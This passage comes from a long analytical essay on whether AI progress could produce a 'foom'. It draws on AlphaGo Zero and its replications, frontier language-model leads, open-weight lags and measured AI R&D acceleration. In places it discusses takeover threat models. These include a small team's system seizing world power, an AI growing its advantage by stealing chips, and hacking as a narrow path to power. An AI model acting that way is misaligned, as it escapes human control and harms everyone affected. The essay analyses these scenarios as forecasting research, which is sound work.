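Even if a simple method could produce general ability, a foom would also require one project to stay ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence that this could happen. As he understood Hanson, adapting AI to any field takes many components that companies across the market develop and make available to one another, so no single laboratory should pull far ahead. But DeepMind had done so with a much simpler system. If others couldn't build AlphaGo Zero, he attributed that to Google's TPUs, which weren't generally available to other companies, to DeepMind's "silo of expertise" in making existing ideas work, or to both.

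DeepMind depended on outsiders for ideas rather than components. Researchers elsewhere had invented and published both residual networks and Monte Carlo tree search.

### Firms and nations

Hanson had already answered much of this in a 2016 blog post about AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. He granted that a small team working in secret can often innovate well in one of a firm's products. He also accepted that the gains are lumpy, because the same effort can bring a lot or almost nothing, and one innovation sometimes makes a big difference to a product. But, as in 2011, he thought that most of the value came from many small innovations, and that most innovation came from detailed practice and only a little from abstract theory.

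A nation combines the work of a great many such teams, and no single innovation matters much to its total output. It would also hurt itself badly by closing its borders to other nations' ideas. Nations therefore grow much more steadily than firms do.

Suppose each product has a 10% chance per year of doubling in value and otherwise stays the same. In a given year, a firm with one product either doubles in value or does not grow. A nation with 10,000 equal and independent products grows by about 10% every year, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points.

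Hanson argued that software follows the same pattern. Large teams build broad programs such as operating systems and share most of their tools with other teams, and each innovation makes less difference to the whole. An AGI would need near-human competence at almost every mental task that matters to an economy, so its scope would be like a nation's. Because a Go program has the scope of only one product, a small team's large gain in Go was not obviously unusual.

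This is a good answer to the inference Yudkowsky drew in 2017, since Hanson's view had allowed for a laboratory that gets far ahead in one narrow field. But the argument could fail, because the calculation assumes that products improve independently. If one innovation could double the value of all 10,000 at once, the nation's growth would be as lumpy as the firm's. Hanson similarly said that supporters of foom must believe small teams that share little can produce innovations far more general and lumpy than usual, perhaps because those innovations rest more on mathematics and basic theory.

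A commenter on the post doubted that a foom requires such broad abilities. An agent might be able to take over the world without knowing how to manufacture anything, and one with a huge income might lose a fight against a small army. Hanson's argument supports a prediction of steady progress only for broad abilities, so it is less reassuring if a narrow one, such as hacking, is enough to gain power.

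Hanson also proposed a test in which those who expected a foom could build a dataset of software projects and innovations, recording their scope, cost and value, the size of each team and how much it shared with others. If a group of AI programs stood out for broader scope and lumpier gains, statisticians could estimate the chance that one small team would end up with a large share of AGI's power. He thought that chance was above zero but that foom got more attention than its importance justified.

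Nobody seems to have built this dataset in the ten years since, though breakdowns of individual programs exist. One commenter mentioned a paper about the program that beat the champion at another board game, Arimaa. The program gained about 400 Elo points in a year. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many more added small amounts. This is the pattern Hanson expected, but a program for one game can't show whether unusually general innovations exist.

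### How long DeepMind's lead lasted

DeepMind published its method but released neither its code nor its trained network. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, released a free version of the program, *Leela Zero*, on 25 October 2017, a week after the announcement. Its project page describes it as "for all intents and purposes" an open-source AlphaGo Zero, but it lacked the network's trained parameters.

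Pascutto asked volunteers to help compute them because the job was far too big for one machine. According to Shine's *Belgian reinvents Leela Zero and upsets Chinese professionals as go gets overhaul*, they started on 10 November, and about 500 people connected their computers each day. Pascutto guessed that the project was still several hundred times slower than DeepMind. After four months Leela Zero was beating strong professionals, including Chinese national champions, but it sometimes made very amateurish mistakes.

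Facebook had far more hardware. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype that its researchers trained in April 2018 and tested against four of the world's top 30 players. The program won all 20 games, taking 50 seconds per move while the humans had no time limit. It also beat Leela Zero 980–18, a gap of about 700 Elo points.

Facebook trained the full version on 2,000 GPUs for about 16 days, and it reached superhuman strength after nine. The researchers had to settle several details that DeepMind had left out of its papers, including the value of the constant k in the search bonus. They judged their program "arguably comparable" to the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, but nobody could check this with a match because DeepMind's programs weren't available.

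| Program | Date | Training hardware | Evidence of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | October 2017 | Probably thousands of TPUs | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| Leela Zero | March 2018 | Volunteers' computers | Beat strong professionals |
| ELF OpenGo prototype | April 2018 | Not stated | Beat top professionals 20–0 |
| ELF OpenGo, final version | 2019 | 2,000 GPUs | About 150 Elo above the prototype |
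| KataGo | 2019 | At most 28 GPUs | Beat the final ELF OpenGo 239–161 |

Outsiders had a clearly superhuman program about six months after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind's real lead was longer, because it had the program before the announcement, the version it trained for 40 days was stronger than the one Facebook claimed to match, and it had moved on to AlphaZero by December 2017.

### Fewer than thirty GPUs

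The last program in the table was largely one person's work. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which Wu developed at Jane Street, the trading firm where Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated in 2011. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo started from random play. It trained for 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years. Facebook's final program had taken about 74 GPU-years, roughly 50 times as much.

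To find the source of the savings, Wu removed one improvement at a time, trained each reduced version for about two days and measured how much longer it took to reach a given strength.

| Improvement | Speed-up | Specific to Go? |
|---|---|---|
| Search deeply on only some moves, so that the program finishes more games | 1.37× | No |
| Make the search try unlikely moves, then remove those tries from the training target | 1.25× | No |
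| Let the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60× | No |
| Also predict the opponent's reply | 1.30× | No |
| Also predict the score and who will own each point | 1.65× | Yes |
| Tell the network about ladders and other features of the game | 1.55× | Yes |

Training the network to predict who will own each point on the board brought the largest gain. Errors in these predictions show which part of the board the network misjudged, which a loss alone does not. Wu suggested that the same method would help with other problems whose result depends on many smaller results.

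The six speed-ups multiply to about 9.1, with a factor of 3.6 from the four general ones and 2.6 from the two specific to Go. Wu thought 9.1 was too low because some of the improvements were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. He attributed part of the remaining difference to engineering. On a logarithmic scale, the best single change accounts for less than a quarter of the measured gain, much as in Arimaa.

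KataGo's efficiency thus came, as Hanson describes, from many small innovations, some useful in only one domain. But Wu was improving a method that DeepMind had introduced in one large step. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* supports Hanson's view of how a good method improves but leaves open how such methods first appear. KataGo kept improving, and researchers attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) because it was the strongest Go program available to the public. By then its networks had received over 15,000 GPU-days of training, about 30 times the original run.

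The replications help separate Yudkowsky's two explanations for DeepMind's lead. Expertise was not much of a barrier once the paper was out, since Pascutto needed only a week to write his version. Hardware was a serious barrier, which Facebook could overcome in months and volunteers only slowly, but it was temporary because Wu's changes greatly reduced the computation needed.

All of this depended on DeepMind's decision to publish. Several other companies had strong Go programs, and Pascutto told Shine that "we do not know about their methods" because those teams published nothing. If DeepMind had also published nothing, its lead could have lasted much longer, though the Go record doesn't show how much longer. Hanson had expected secrets to leak as employees changed jobs, but no leak was needed here because DeepMind published its methods.

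### Leads in language models

Language models are a better test than Go, because a lead in Go has limited bearing on a system as broad as an economy. When Kokotajlo compared GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero in 2020, in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, he thought it unclear whether one project had pulled far ahead. About a year later he estimated that GPT-3 had been "about a year or two ahead of everyone else" and that another system had only recently surpassed it decisively. He added that other laboratories might have had better systems in private. If he was right, OpenAI's lead in a fairly general system lasted longer than DeepMind's public lead in Go, which favours Yudkowsky's view.

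The leading laboratories have since moved much closer together. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave scores for October 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra: 169
- OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol: 168
- Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1: 166

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150 on this scale. The best score therefore rose by 19 points in 14 months. At that pace, the three points between Google and the leaders represent about two months of progress. Positions can also change quickly. A Gemini model Google released in early September scored only 157.

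Another way to measure a lead is by how soon the public can download an equally good model. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the best closed ones, and it put the lag at four months for the first months of 2026.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

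*How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached their scores earlier with models they kept private. The public lags are therefore probably shorter than the leaders' actual advantage.

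Hacking matters here because it is one of the narrow abilities that might bring power without broad economic ability. In August 2026, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), a British government institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Two months later, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months. Among the closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had the same cybersecurity score, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a clear public lead over the other.

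These figures favour Hanson's conclusion, since no laboratory now has a public lead as long as the one Kokotajlo attributed to OpenAI. They are a poorer fit for the market Yudkowsky described, because each leading company trains whole models that work across many fields instead of assembling them from parts that specialists sell. Hanson's 2011 account, in which rivals stay close because everyone's secrets leak, is a more plausible explanation.

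How much a lead is worth depends on takeoff speed. Suppose a follower goes through the same stages as the leader after a delay of L, and that ability doubles every T. The leader is then always 2^(L/T) times as capable. For a delay of three months:

- if ability doubles every year, the ratio is 2^0.25, or about 1.2
- if it doubles every month, the ratio is 2³, or 8
- if it doubles every week, the ratio is 2¹³, or about 8,000

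A gap that makes little difference at today's pace could be decisive in a takeoff lasting weeks, which is what Yudkowsky expected. The calculation assumes the delay stays at three months. If faster AI also helped followers copy or rediscover the leader's ideas sooner, the delay would shrink and the ratio would grow more slowly, or not at all.

### Whether a small team could still do it

Yudkowsky had expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry, so three large companies being close together is also far from what he had imagined. Christiano has cited this expectation as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement. He pointed out that AI projects now cost billions of dollars and that giant projects produce more and more of the important results. He found the idea of nine people taking over the world with AI "even more improbable and crazy" than it had seemed at the time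 of the debate. People were now discussing whether a company worth $10 trillion could grow explosively to $300 trillion, which he called a different game.

Christiano's criticism is strong against the idea that a small group could get far ahead, but weaker against foom. A company that grew thirtyfold while the rest of the world stood still might well become more capable than everyone else combined. AlphaGo Zero doesn't do much to support the small-group idea either, since DeepMind had Google's chips.

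Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argued that a small team could still do it, though not with language models. Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain as a guide to future AI, doesn't expect language models ever to reach superintelligence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The outer layer of the human brain, the cortex, uses more or less one learning algorithm throughout. The design of the whole brain fits in a small genome, and people used it to invent farming, science and rockets. So there must be a fairly simple method for general intelligence that AI researchers haven't found.
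2. A system using this method could learn from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card.
3. Language models get most of their power from imitating human text, which brings them quickly to the level of existing knowledge but not easily beyond it. A brain-like system would have to work its way up from nothing, as AlphaZero did. Most of the difficulty would come before it could do anything impressive.
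4. After that point, superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research and at most about two years, perhaps much less. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, has millions of person-years of research for the same step.

Byrnes thought that once the method was known, tens of thousands of people and groups around the world could train such a system. He expected a sharp, local takeoff even without recursive self-improvement, which he thought would shorten it only a little. Yudkowsky had drawn a similar lesson from the speed of progress in Go.

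Byrnes offered his numbers as guesses and didn't defend the estimate of one graphics card there. He conceded that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake, but said an idea can still stay hidden. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove despite a $1 million prize. An AI-assisted proof followed in November 2026. The example still shows that a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick solution, but the proof casts doubt on his expectation that language models would remain ordinary research aids, like a search engine. If AI systems help to find the missing method, the companies with the most AI and the most chips have a better chance of finding it first.

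Go is a mixed precedent for his case. AlphaZero went quickly from strong human play to far beyond it, which supports the third step. But the first team to succeed needed thousands of chips, and outside researchers took more than a year to bring the number below thirty. If a brain-like method developed in the same way, its first success would probably happen in a large data centre. Byrnes instead expects researchers to make the method efficient before it succeeds, while it still seems unimportant, because nobody would run a year-long training if a few months of work could make it much shorter.

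In a note from July 2026, Byrnes added that the long series of small improvements in language models came from their reliance on data and computing power, and wouldn't recur in a brain-like system. KataGo is a partial counterexample because it used no human data and still improved through many small changes, although it relied on a lot of computing power.

If a small team can use a method, others can copy it. In Go, a programmer rebuilt the leader's system from a paper in a week, and a large company had a superhuman version about six months later. Byrnes expects the first system to gain an advantage that grows by itself, for instance by stealing chips and using them to get more. The first team would then have to keep its method secret or win before the copies were ready.

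## Whether Go jumped, and whether general AI would

If ability rose fast enough, the first owner of a method might get far enough ahead even if others could copy it. Yudkowsky argued that Go programs had gone from hopeless against professionals to far beyond them in two years, without redesigning themselves. He wrote that this "says you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

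The argument applies to general AI only if progress in Go really jumped and whatever made it jump is also present when people build general systems.

### Computer Go before AlphaGo

Go programs had been improving for decades before DeepMind started working on Go. The biggest earlier advance came in 2006, when the French researcher Rémi Coulom used Monte Carlo tree search in his program Crazy Stone. By about 2011, Crazy Stone and its Japanese rival Zen were ranked as strong amateurs on internet servers. In March 2012, Zen beat the veteran professional Masaki Takemiya twice, starting with five extra stones on the board in the first game and four in the second. A year later, Crazy Stone beat another veteran professional, Yoshio Ishida, also with four extra stones. Without the extra stones, a professional would still have won almost every game, so Yudkowsky's description of the starting point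 is fair for even games.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none with no head start. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol.

People who extended the earlier trend arrived at very different dates. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the curve of previous years and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in about four years, which was off by one year. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that programs had been gaining about one dan (a rank on the amateur scale) per year, and thought they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Bostrom's forecast was worse even though he had more recent data, because programs had improved more slowly after 2011.

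By the eve of the Lee Sedol match, forecasters as a group had come to favor AlphaGo. In 2021 Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, had given the program a 20% chance. Another participant in the discussion looked up the forecasts. On the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, AlphaGo's chance stood at 65% on 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, and had been fairly stable since early February. On Metaculus, another forecasting site, it stood at 64%. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only superforecasters, while both sites were open to anyone, and he linked to one superforecaster's comment from the time. A fair number of people on Metaculus had chosen 20%, but over 80% of the forecasters there had gone higher.

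The correction weakens his claim that good forecasters were badly wrong about the match, but DeepMind had still surprised people a few weeks earlier by revealing how strong its program already was. When the company disclosed its win over Fan Hui in January, the probability on a Metaculus question about 2016 rose from roughly 20% to 90%, by one participant's account.

### Five years at once, or one

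AI Impacts, the research group led by Katja Grace, has a way of measuring such surprises. It calls an advance a discontinuity when it lies well above the past trend, and gives its size in years of earlier progress:

size = (new value − value the trend predicted) / yearly progress on the trend

Go ratings allow a rough calculation. In its 2016 paper on the first AlphaGo, DeepMind treated a gap of about 230 Elo points as one amateur dan, so Bostrom's trend of one dan per year is about 230 points per year. The same paper rated Crazy Stone, the best earlier program, at 1,929. It also rated AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. If Crazy Stone was on trend in 2015, the sizes are:

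| Hardware for AlphaGo in 2015 | Elo | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 176 GPUs, many machines | 3,140 | 1,211 | 5.3 |
| 8 GPUs, one machine | 2,890 | 961 | 4.2 |
| 2 GPUs, one machine | 2,738 | 809 | 3.5 |
| 1 GPU, one machine | 2,181 | 252 | 1.1 |

AlphaGo was about a year ahead of the trend on one graphics card and more than five years ahead on 176. Shortly before the Lee Sedol match, Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy, argued that people should allow for AlphaGo's unusual hardware before calling it a break in the trend. But hardware cannot account for the whole jump, because AlphaGo was already three and a half years ahead on two cards, in a machine a hobbyist could have owned. The second card added 557 Elo points, which suggests that a single card had not provided enough computation for the program's networks.

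The table also covers only the hardware that played the games. DeepMind had used dozens more GPUs to train the networks, and its paper had 20 authors, while one person or a small team had written each of the earlier programs. Nobody has a good estimate of how much stronger the old approach would have become with the same money, so adjusting the trend for total effort is a matter of judgement.

The same calculation for the 40-day AlphaGo Zero gives a lead of 3,256 points over Crazy Stone, or about 14 years of progress at the earlier rate, made in two years. This is an overestimate to some degree, because games between related programs inflate ratings and dan ranks mean little above the human range. Training hardware can explain some of this part of the gain, because the last two versions took over ten times as much computation to train as any earlier AI system, but playing hardware can't,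 since AlphaGo Zero used four chips in its matches.

So Go did jump, by at least several years of progress. The jump was modest by the standards of AI Impacts, whose researchers examined nearly forty historical trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. They found ten events that clearly gained more than a century of earlier progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. They had sought out such cases, so the rate for technology in general is presumably lower. In February 2018 the group published a review of the arguments for expecting a large discontinuity around AGI, including AlphaZero's rapid success. None convinced it that such a discontinuity was more likely than this low base rate suggests.

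Large jumps are rare, which is a reason to doubt that general AI would make one, but they do happen, as with nuclear weapons. A jump equal to a few years of progress at the earlier rate is small by AI Impacts' standard, but it could matter a great deal if it came at the right moment. AlphaGo's jump, for example, took Go programs from a level where professionals could beat them after giving them a four-stone handicap to one where professionals couldn't win.

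### Takeoff measured by the world economy

Paul Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds*, published the day after the AI Impacts review, is the best-known case for general AI arriving gradually. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At 3% annual growth, output takes more than 20 years to double, so even his "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. He claims that people would notice AI transforming the economy before any system could transform it overnight.

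A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, uses a simple model to locate the border between slow and fast. Suppose that AI can substitute for human work, that human output is 1, and that AI output A grows by a factor g each year. The first one-year doubling begins when

1 + gA = 2(1 + A), which gives A = 1/(g − 2).

If AI output triples every year, AI already produces as much as people do when the first one-year doubling of the economy begins. Over the previous four years, total output has risen from about 1.01 to 2 times human output. Ordinary growth in human output pushes this just past a doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grows tenfold every year, AI produces only an eighth as much as people do when the one-year doubling begins. The economy has grown by only that eighth, plus ordinary growth, so the takeoff is fast. In this model, the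 border between slow and fast lies near threefold growth per year.

Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, checked whether world output had ever doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found no clear case in the past 5,000 years. Output doubled in the three centuries after 1300 without having doubled over the previous 1,200 years. But he treated this as a recovery from a setback, because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300 and had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200.

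People closer to Yudkowsky have objected to defining takeoff by output. One objection is that a slow takeoff by this definition requires that AI be able to double the economy in a year, that weaker AI be able to double it in four, and that several years pass before anybody builds a superintelligence. If companies take years to adopt existing AI, or if research moves much faster than adoption, the four-year doubling never happens. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects more broadly to using economic growth to measure progress in AI, because a project could gain a decisive advantage in software or weapons while official statistics still looked normal.

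AlphaGo Zero went from random play to superhuman play in three days of training. In his essay, Christiano agreed that machine-learning systems often go from useless to excellent within days, but thought this almost irrelevant to takeoff. He argued that the relevant measure is how much better the finished system is than one that somebody could have trained six months earlier. If a general AI could take over the world, a slightly weaker one would already have been enormously profitable, and someone would have built it. By this test, AlphaGo Zero should be compared with AlphaGo Master, which had been playing professionals online nine months before and was 327 points weaker, rather than with its own random play at the start of training.

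### Whether Go jumped because few had tried

In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to Go in a series of written conversations about takeoff speeds, which MIRI published. Christiano attributed the jump to a lack of earlier investment. There was little money in a strong Go program, so hobbyists and a few academics had made most of the progress, leaving easy gains for anyone with a large budget. When Google's DeepMind began investing, progress sped up. He argued that general AI would be different because it is so valuable that many well-funded teams would make each improvement as soon as it became possible.

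This account also predicts that AlphaZero should have jumped less in chess, where programmers had competed for decades, and it did. AlphaZero scored 64% against Stockfish in 2017, a lead of about 100 Elo points, and 57.5% in the longer match, a lead of about 52. Stockfish itself improved by about 150 points between that version, from late 2016, and Stockfish 11 in January 2020, or nearly 50 points a year. AlphaZero was therefore one to two years ahead of the ordinary trend in chess, despite its vastly greater processing power. By a similar calculation, DeepMind's first Go program was four or five years ahead. Chess and Go are a small sample, but they fit Christiano's explanation better than the idea that this kind of learning method jumps wherever people apply it. Chess programs were also closer to the best possible play, where any improvement wins fewer games, so the lower investment in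 Go may not be the only reason for the difference.

Yudkowsky had an answer that doesn't depend on investment. In a passage reproduced in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he argued that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. AlphaGo added very little to what AI researchers already knew, since neural networks, tree search and chips that multiply matrices quickly all existed. Anyone could list its technical precursors, "but they wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability". Investors can only pay for gains that somebody knows how to get, and the last insight may add more ability than the previous nineteen together.

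The page on Issawiki, a personal wiki, also raises the question of how good DeepMind's second-best attempt was, and the answer would help to decide between them. If its researchers had tried many designs that worked nearly as well, progress inside the company was smoother than it looked from outside, and the jump came from keeping the attempts private. If one design was far better than everything before it, DeepMind saw a jump too. DeepMind has not published the strength of the designs it discarded. The author also wonders whether economic incentives would have made progress more gradual, and notes that somebody could test a related question by giving students modern computers and only a 1980s understanding of neural networks.

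On 3 November 2021 Yudkowsky brought a new example. EfficientZero, a program by researchers in Beijing and Berkeley, had learned a set of Atari video games from about two hours of play each. It did roughly as well as DeepMind's well-known Atari program of 2015 had done with 500 times as much data. If the result was real, Yudkowsky said, it was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". The program improved on MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, so he thought the jump had come in an area where DeepMind had already made a substantial effort. (Two weeks earlier he had flagged another result as an iota of evidence for Christiano.)

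Whether the example counts depends on what DeepMind had been trying to do. It had built MuZero mainly to reach the highest possible scores given a great deal of play, and far fewer people had worked on learning from two hours of play. Christiano's account allows for jumps on a neglected measure. But almost any measure can look neglected once somebody has beaten it, so the explanation is testable only if somebody says in advance which areas have enough investment for smooth progress. Chess meets this condition because its decades of competition were on record before AlphaZero.

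Go's record is weak evidence about general AI on either view. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that Go isn't economically important. In the discussion under *[Link] AlphaGo* on LessWrong, a reader objected to inferring from AlphaGo that general AI must be near. When tree search took Go programs to an advanced amateur level, the same reasoning would have suggested that they would soon beat professionals, who have the same kind of brain as strong amateurs, but this took years.

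*The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 summary of why it expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, still uses Go as an example of how quickly a machine can pass through the human range. How quick that looks depends on where the range begins. Go programs took about five years to get from strong amateur play in 2011 to the win over Lee Sedol, which isn't especially fast. Chess took longer. A program called Belle reached master level in 1983, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. For a good part of a career, chess programs were useful to experts but not better than them. Neither record shows which game general intelligence resembles, but two years is the shortest interval anyone could have chosen for Go.

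### Faster progress since 2024

Companies now spend many billions of dollars on general AI, so it meets Christiano's condition far better than Go did. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from April, is a careful attempt to describe the resulting curve. Its researchers took four measures of ability, among them the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, and fitted eight kinds of curve to each. The candidates included a single straight line, an exponential, and the hyperbola

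y = a + b/(t₀ − t),

which rises without limit as the date t approaches t₀. A true runaway would look something like the last. They fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured how badly it predicted the next six months, and then repeated this with more of the data.

Two straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, predicted best on three of the four measures. Companies began releasing reasoning models in 2024 and train them with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. These models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't rule out steeper progress.

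The fourth measure, a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In it, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it, which makes a change harder to detect. But the speed-up may also be narrower than the scores make it look, because the other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning therefore works best.

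Other estimates of the change are similar in size. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated the change on its own index to April 2024, with growth 90% faster afterwards, and cited a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon from October of that year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Greenblatt calculated that the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. He had thought that scaling up reinforcement learning might bring a year of much faster progress. But progress was perhaps 50% faster by this measure and "didn't involve any very large jumps", although several companies had finished training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

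This history partly supports both sides. AI agents in 2024 were too weak to do much AI research, so the acceleration came from a new training method. Yudkowsky was right that capability can speed up without self-improvement. But the trend line steepened by a factor of only about two, far less than in Go, let alone in a foom, and this happened in a field with many competitors, which fits Christiano's argument.

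### A sevenfold break at OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI published data with a much sharper bend. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's record of how well its models predict text before any further training. The measure is called loss, or log-perplexity. For a text of N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code that the models hadn't trained on.

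Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two line segments to the loss figures for models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This can be compared with Go using AI Impacts' measure, which expresses a jump as years of progress at the earlier rate. Nine months at the new rate lowers loss by about 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate, so OpenAI gained roughly four and a half years on its earlier trend. That is about the size of AlphaGo's lead in 2015, and the gain was in the central technology of the most heavily funded part of AI.

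Taken at face value, this is the best recent evidence against Christiano's view of how well-funded fields behave. But the old trend was unusually flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models became far more capable, but nearly all of the gain came from reasoning and other training after the first stage. Even a modest improvement in the loss would therefore look fast compared with the trend over those years.

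gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued on LessWrong that the bend mostly reflects a delayed catch-up. On this account OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training. It kept accumulating research ideas and chips in the meantime. Around March 2026 it solved its problems, applied two years' worth of improvements at once and then trained several larger models in quick succession. gw noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the first of these models in similar terms, as two years of research arriving together. gw didn't claim to know that this was the cause, but thought METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

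If gw is right, the episode closely resembles Go, because progress in one direction stopped while the means for further progress accumulated, and then much of that progress came at once. Yudkowsky can point out that even a rich company with many competitors had such a backlog. Christiano's side can reply that the backlog was OpenAI's, so other companies may have made the same gains earlier and more smoothly.

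The measurement is also uncertain. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which might affect the comparison. Mowshowitz doubted that an artefact explains the bend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news item about a METR note of 5 December, the broader capability indexes show no matching break for these models. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use many tokens of output, which a measure of single-token prediction would miss. The sevenfold figure therefore describes one component of ability, and overall ability has risen more evenly.

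### Anthropic's speed-up and everyone else's

For a foom, it would matter whether progress is speeding up across the industry or inside one company. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to measure any speed-up there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on about fifteen interviews and on internal data about tests, chips, staff and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

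When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. If Anthropic's 1.9 is right, its progress has accelerated more than the industry's. METR offered two other possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Even if both rates are exact, they imply a limited lead. After a year at 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would have gained half a year of old-pace progress on a field moving at 1.4 times that pace. The field would need 0.5 ÷ 1.4 years, or about four months, to make that up. Since the 1.4 includes Anthropic's own models, the other companies are probably slower and the real catch-up time somewhat longer. A lead that grows by about four months each year is a large commercial advantage, but a foom would need the difference between the rates to keep growing.

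*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, added a different explanation after METR's report appeared. On the public index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in the middle or later part of 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, but they had been improving slightly faster to begin with, so this was enough to catch up and take over the frontier. Because each company accelerated only once, the frontier is not moving at four times its original pace, as it roughly would be after two separate doublings. nostalgebraist asked why Anthropic's change shouldn't be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

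That would mean the speed-up came from a method spreading from one company to another, as Hanson's account of leaking secrets suggests. It would also mean that OpenAI's lead in this method lasted about a year, much as Kokotajlo had estimated for GPT-3. But METR guessed that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from AI helping with the research, although it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

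Outsiders can't check that attribution very well. Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions support Yudkowsky's picture in one respect, because a leading company believes it has knowledge its rivals lack and would benefit from, and it can keep that knowledge to itself, at least for now.

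The data METR could publish fit more than one explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and suggested a single jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had rejected a jump with no change in slope, but dprkay found that a jump with a moderate change in slope fits the data quite well.

### Where self-improvement comes back in

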